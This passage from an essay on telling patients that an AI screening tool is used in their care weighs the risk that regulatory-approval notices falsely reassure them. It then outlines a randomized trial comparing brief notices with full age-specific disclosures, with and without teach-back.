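**Patients will be falsely reassured.** This objection deserves more attention than it gets. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, information about regulatory approval doubled the odds that participants thought a label gave them everything they needed to know. It also reduced by 37 percent the odds that they would seek a second opinion. Some of Yoo and colleagues' participants seemed to stop thinking about a tool's other features once they saw that the FDA had cleared it. But a woman over 70 wouldn't learn from the clearance that doctors miss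 more cases in her age group when they use the tool.

Telling patients that "a doctor checks everything" can be just as misleading, because doctors sometimes adopt the AI's mistakes. The better disclosure avoids this by including the number of cases that doctors miss even when they use the AI. It also leaves out regulatory approval. A hospital that wants to include approval should put it after the number of missed cases.

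### How to test a disclosure

Koliou and colleagues call for trials that would mostly test whether AI can help explain surgery to patients. A trial of disclosures about AI would need a different comparison. The woman over 70 and the younger patients at her hospital would be good participants because they face a real choice between a quick reading with AI and a slower one without it.

Researchers could randomly assign patients to one of four groups:

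| | No teach-back | Teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief notice that the hospital uses AI** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Full disclosure with figures for the patient's age group** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The study would mainly compare the full disclosure with the brief notice, since most current disclosure laws require a notice. It would also show how much teach-back adds to each. Where the law allows, a fifth group could receive usual care with no mention of AI. Randomizing whole clinic sessions would be safer than randomizing individual patients, because a doctor who has just given one patient the full disclosure may inadvertently tell the next patient some of it.

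The trial should measure understanding with questions that have correct answers. Researchers could ask patients, for example, how many cases doctors miss with and without the AI, who is responsible for the result, and what alternatives they have. They should ask again a month later. If 50 percent of patients answered correctly after a brief notice and 65 percent after a full disclosure, the trial would need about 170 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized whole sessions rather than individual patients.

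It should also record what patients choose, including whether they skip the scan altogether, and whether the choice fits what they say matters to them. Other useful measures include anxiety, the length of the conversation and how often doctors deliver the disclosure as written.

Trust is harder to measure, because more trust isn't always better. Patients have calibrated trust if they rely on a tool more when it improves their care and less when it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically test this by giving real patients false performance figures for the same device. But they can use the difference in the AI's actual performance between age groups. The AI reduces misses among patients under 70 and increases them among those over 70, so a good disclosure should make younger patients more likely than older ones to choose it. Age may affect attitudes to AI for other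 reasons, so researchers should check whether this gap is wider after the full disclosure than after the brief notice. If the full disclosure makes both age groups equally keen on the AI, it has promoted the tool without calibrating their trust.

Such a trial couldn't show whether disclosure prevents missed diagnoses. Even if every patient in one group used the AI and nobody in the other did, detecting a fall from 20 to 15 missed diagnoses per 10,000 patients would take roughly 110,000 patients per group, about as many as in the entire MASAI trial.
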